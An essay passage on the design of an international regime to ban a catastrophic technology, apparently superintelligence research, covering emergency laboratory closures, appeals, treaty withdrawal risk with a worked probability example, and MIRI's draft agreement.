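A body that closes laboratories could combine these safeguards. Its officials might act alone in an emergency, because a dangerous experiment could be over before a panel met. Their order would lapse after 30 days unless a panel confirmed it, and no panel member would come from a state with a competing laboratory. An independent reviewer would then hear the owner's appeal and could award compensation. The body would need guaranteed funding for these safeguards, because a reviewer without money to travel would offer little protection. Even a fair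 review can come too late to undo the harm, as it did for Bustani.

### Easy exit and a halt that must hold everywhere

A right to leave gives a regime some reason to treat its members well. All the treaties in the table allow withdrawal, but few states have withdrawn. Bolivia's brief exit from the 1961 drug treaty endangered nobody in other countries. North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty was far more harmful, but the treaty still benefits its other members, because each country without nuclear weapons makes the world somewhat safer.

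If one country's project could cause a worldwide catastrophe, a ban may fail completely even if almost every country obeys it. As an invented example, suppose 20 countries could do the forbidden work and each had a 1 percent chance of leaving the ban in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would leave is 18 percent a year (1 − 0.99²⁰) and 87 percent over ten years. With only three capable countries, it is 3 percent a year and 26 percent over ten years. Exit therefore becomes harder to allow as the technology gets cheaper and more countries can do the dangerous work.

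MIRI's draft discourages withdrawal by making it ruinous for every member except the two founders, who alone can amend the agreement. Other members would lose most of their power to leave without gaining any power to change the rules. A fairer agreement would give them votes on the rules in exchange for accepting a long notice period, during which inspections would continue. This would not remove the problem of withdrawal, because a determined government could still leave when the notice period ended.

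Researchers would also lose the kind of exit that Somin values, because they could not move abroad to prove a worldwide ban mistaken. A regime could restore some of this freedom by letting scientists apply to test their claims at a secure international site, with independent scientists judging the applications. Tests in a high-security American laboratory did something similar for gene splicing. There may be no equally safe test for superintelligence, so a researcher who thought the ban unnecessary might be unable to settle the matter by experiment.
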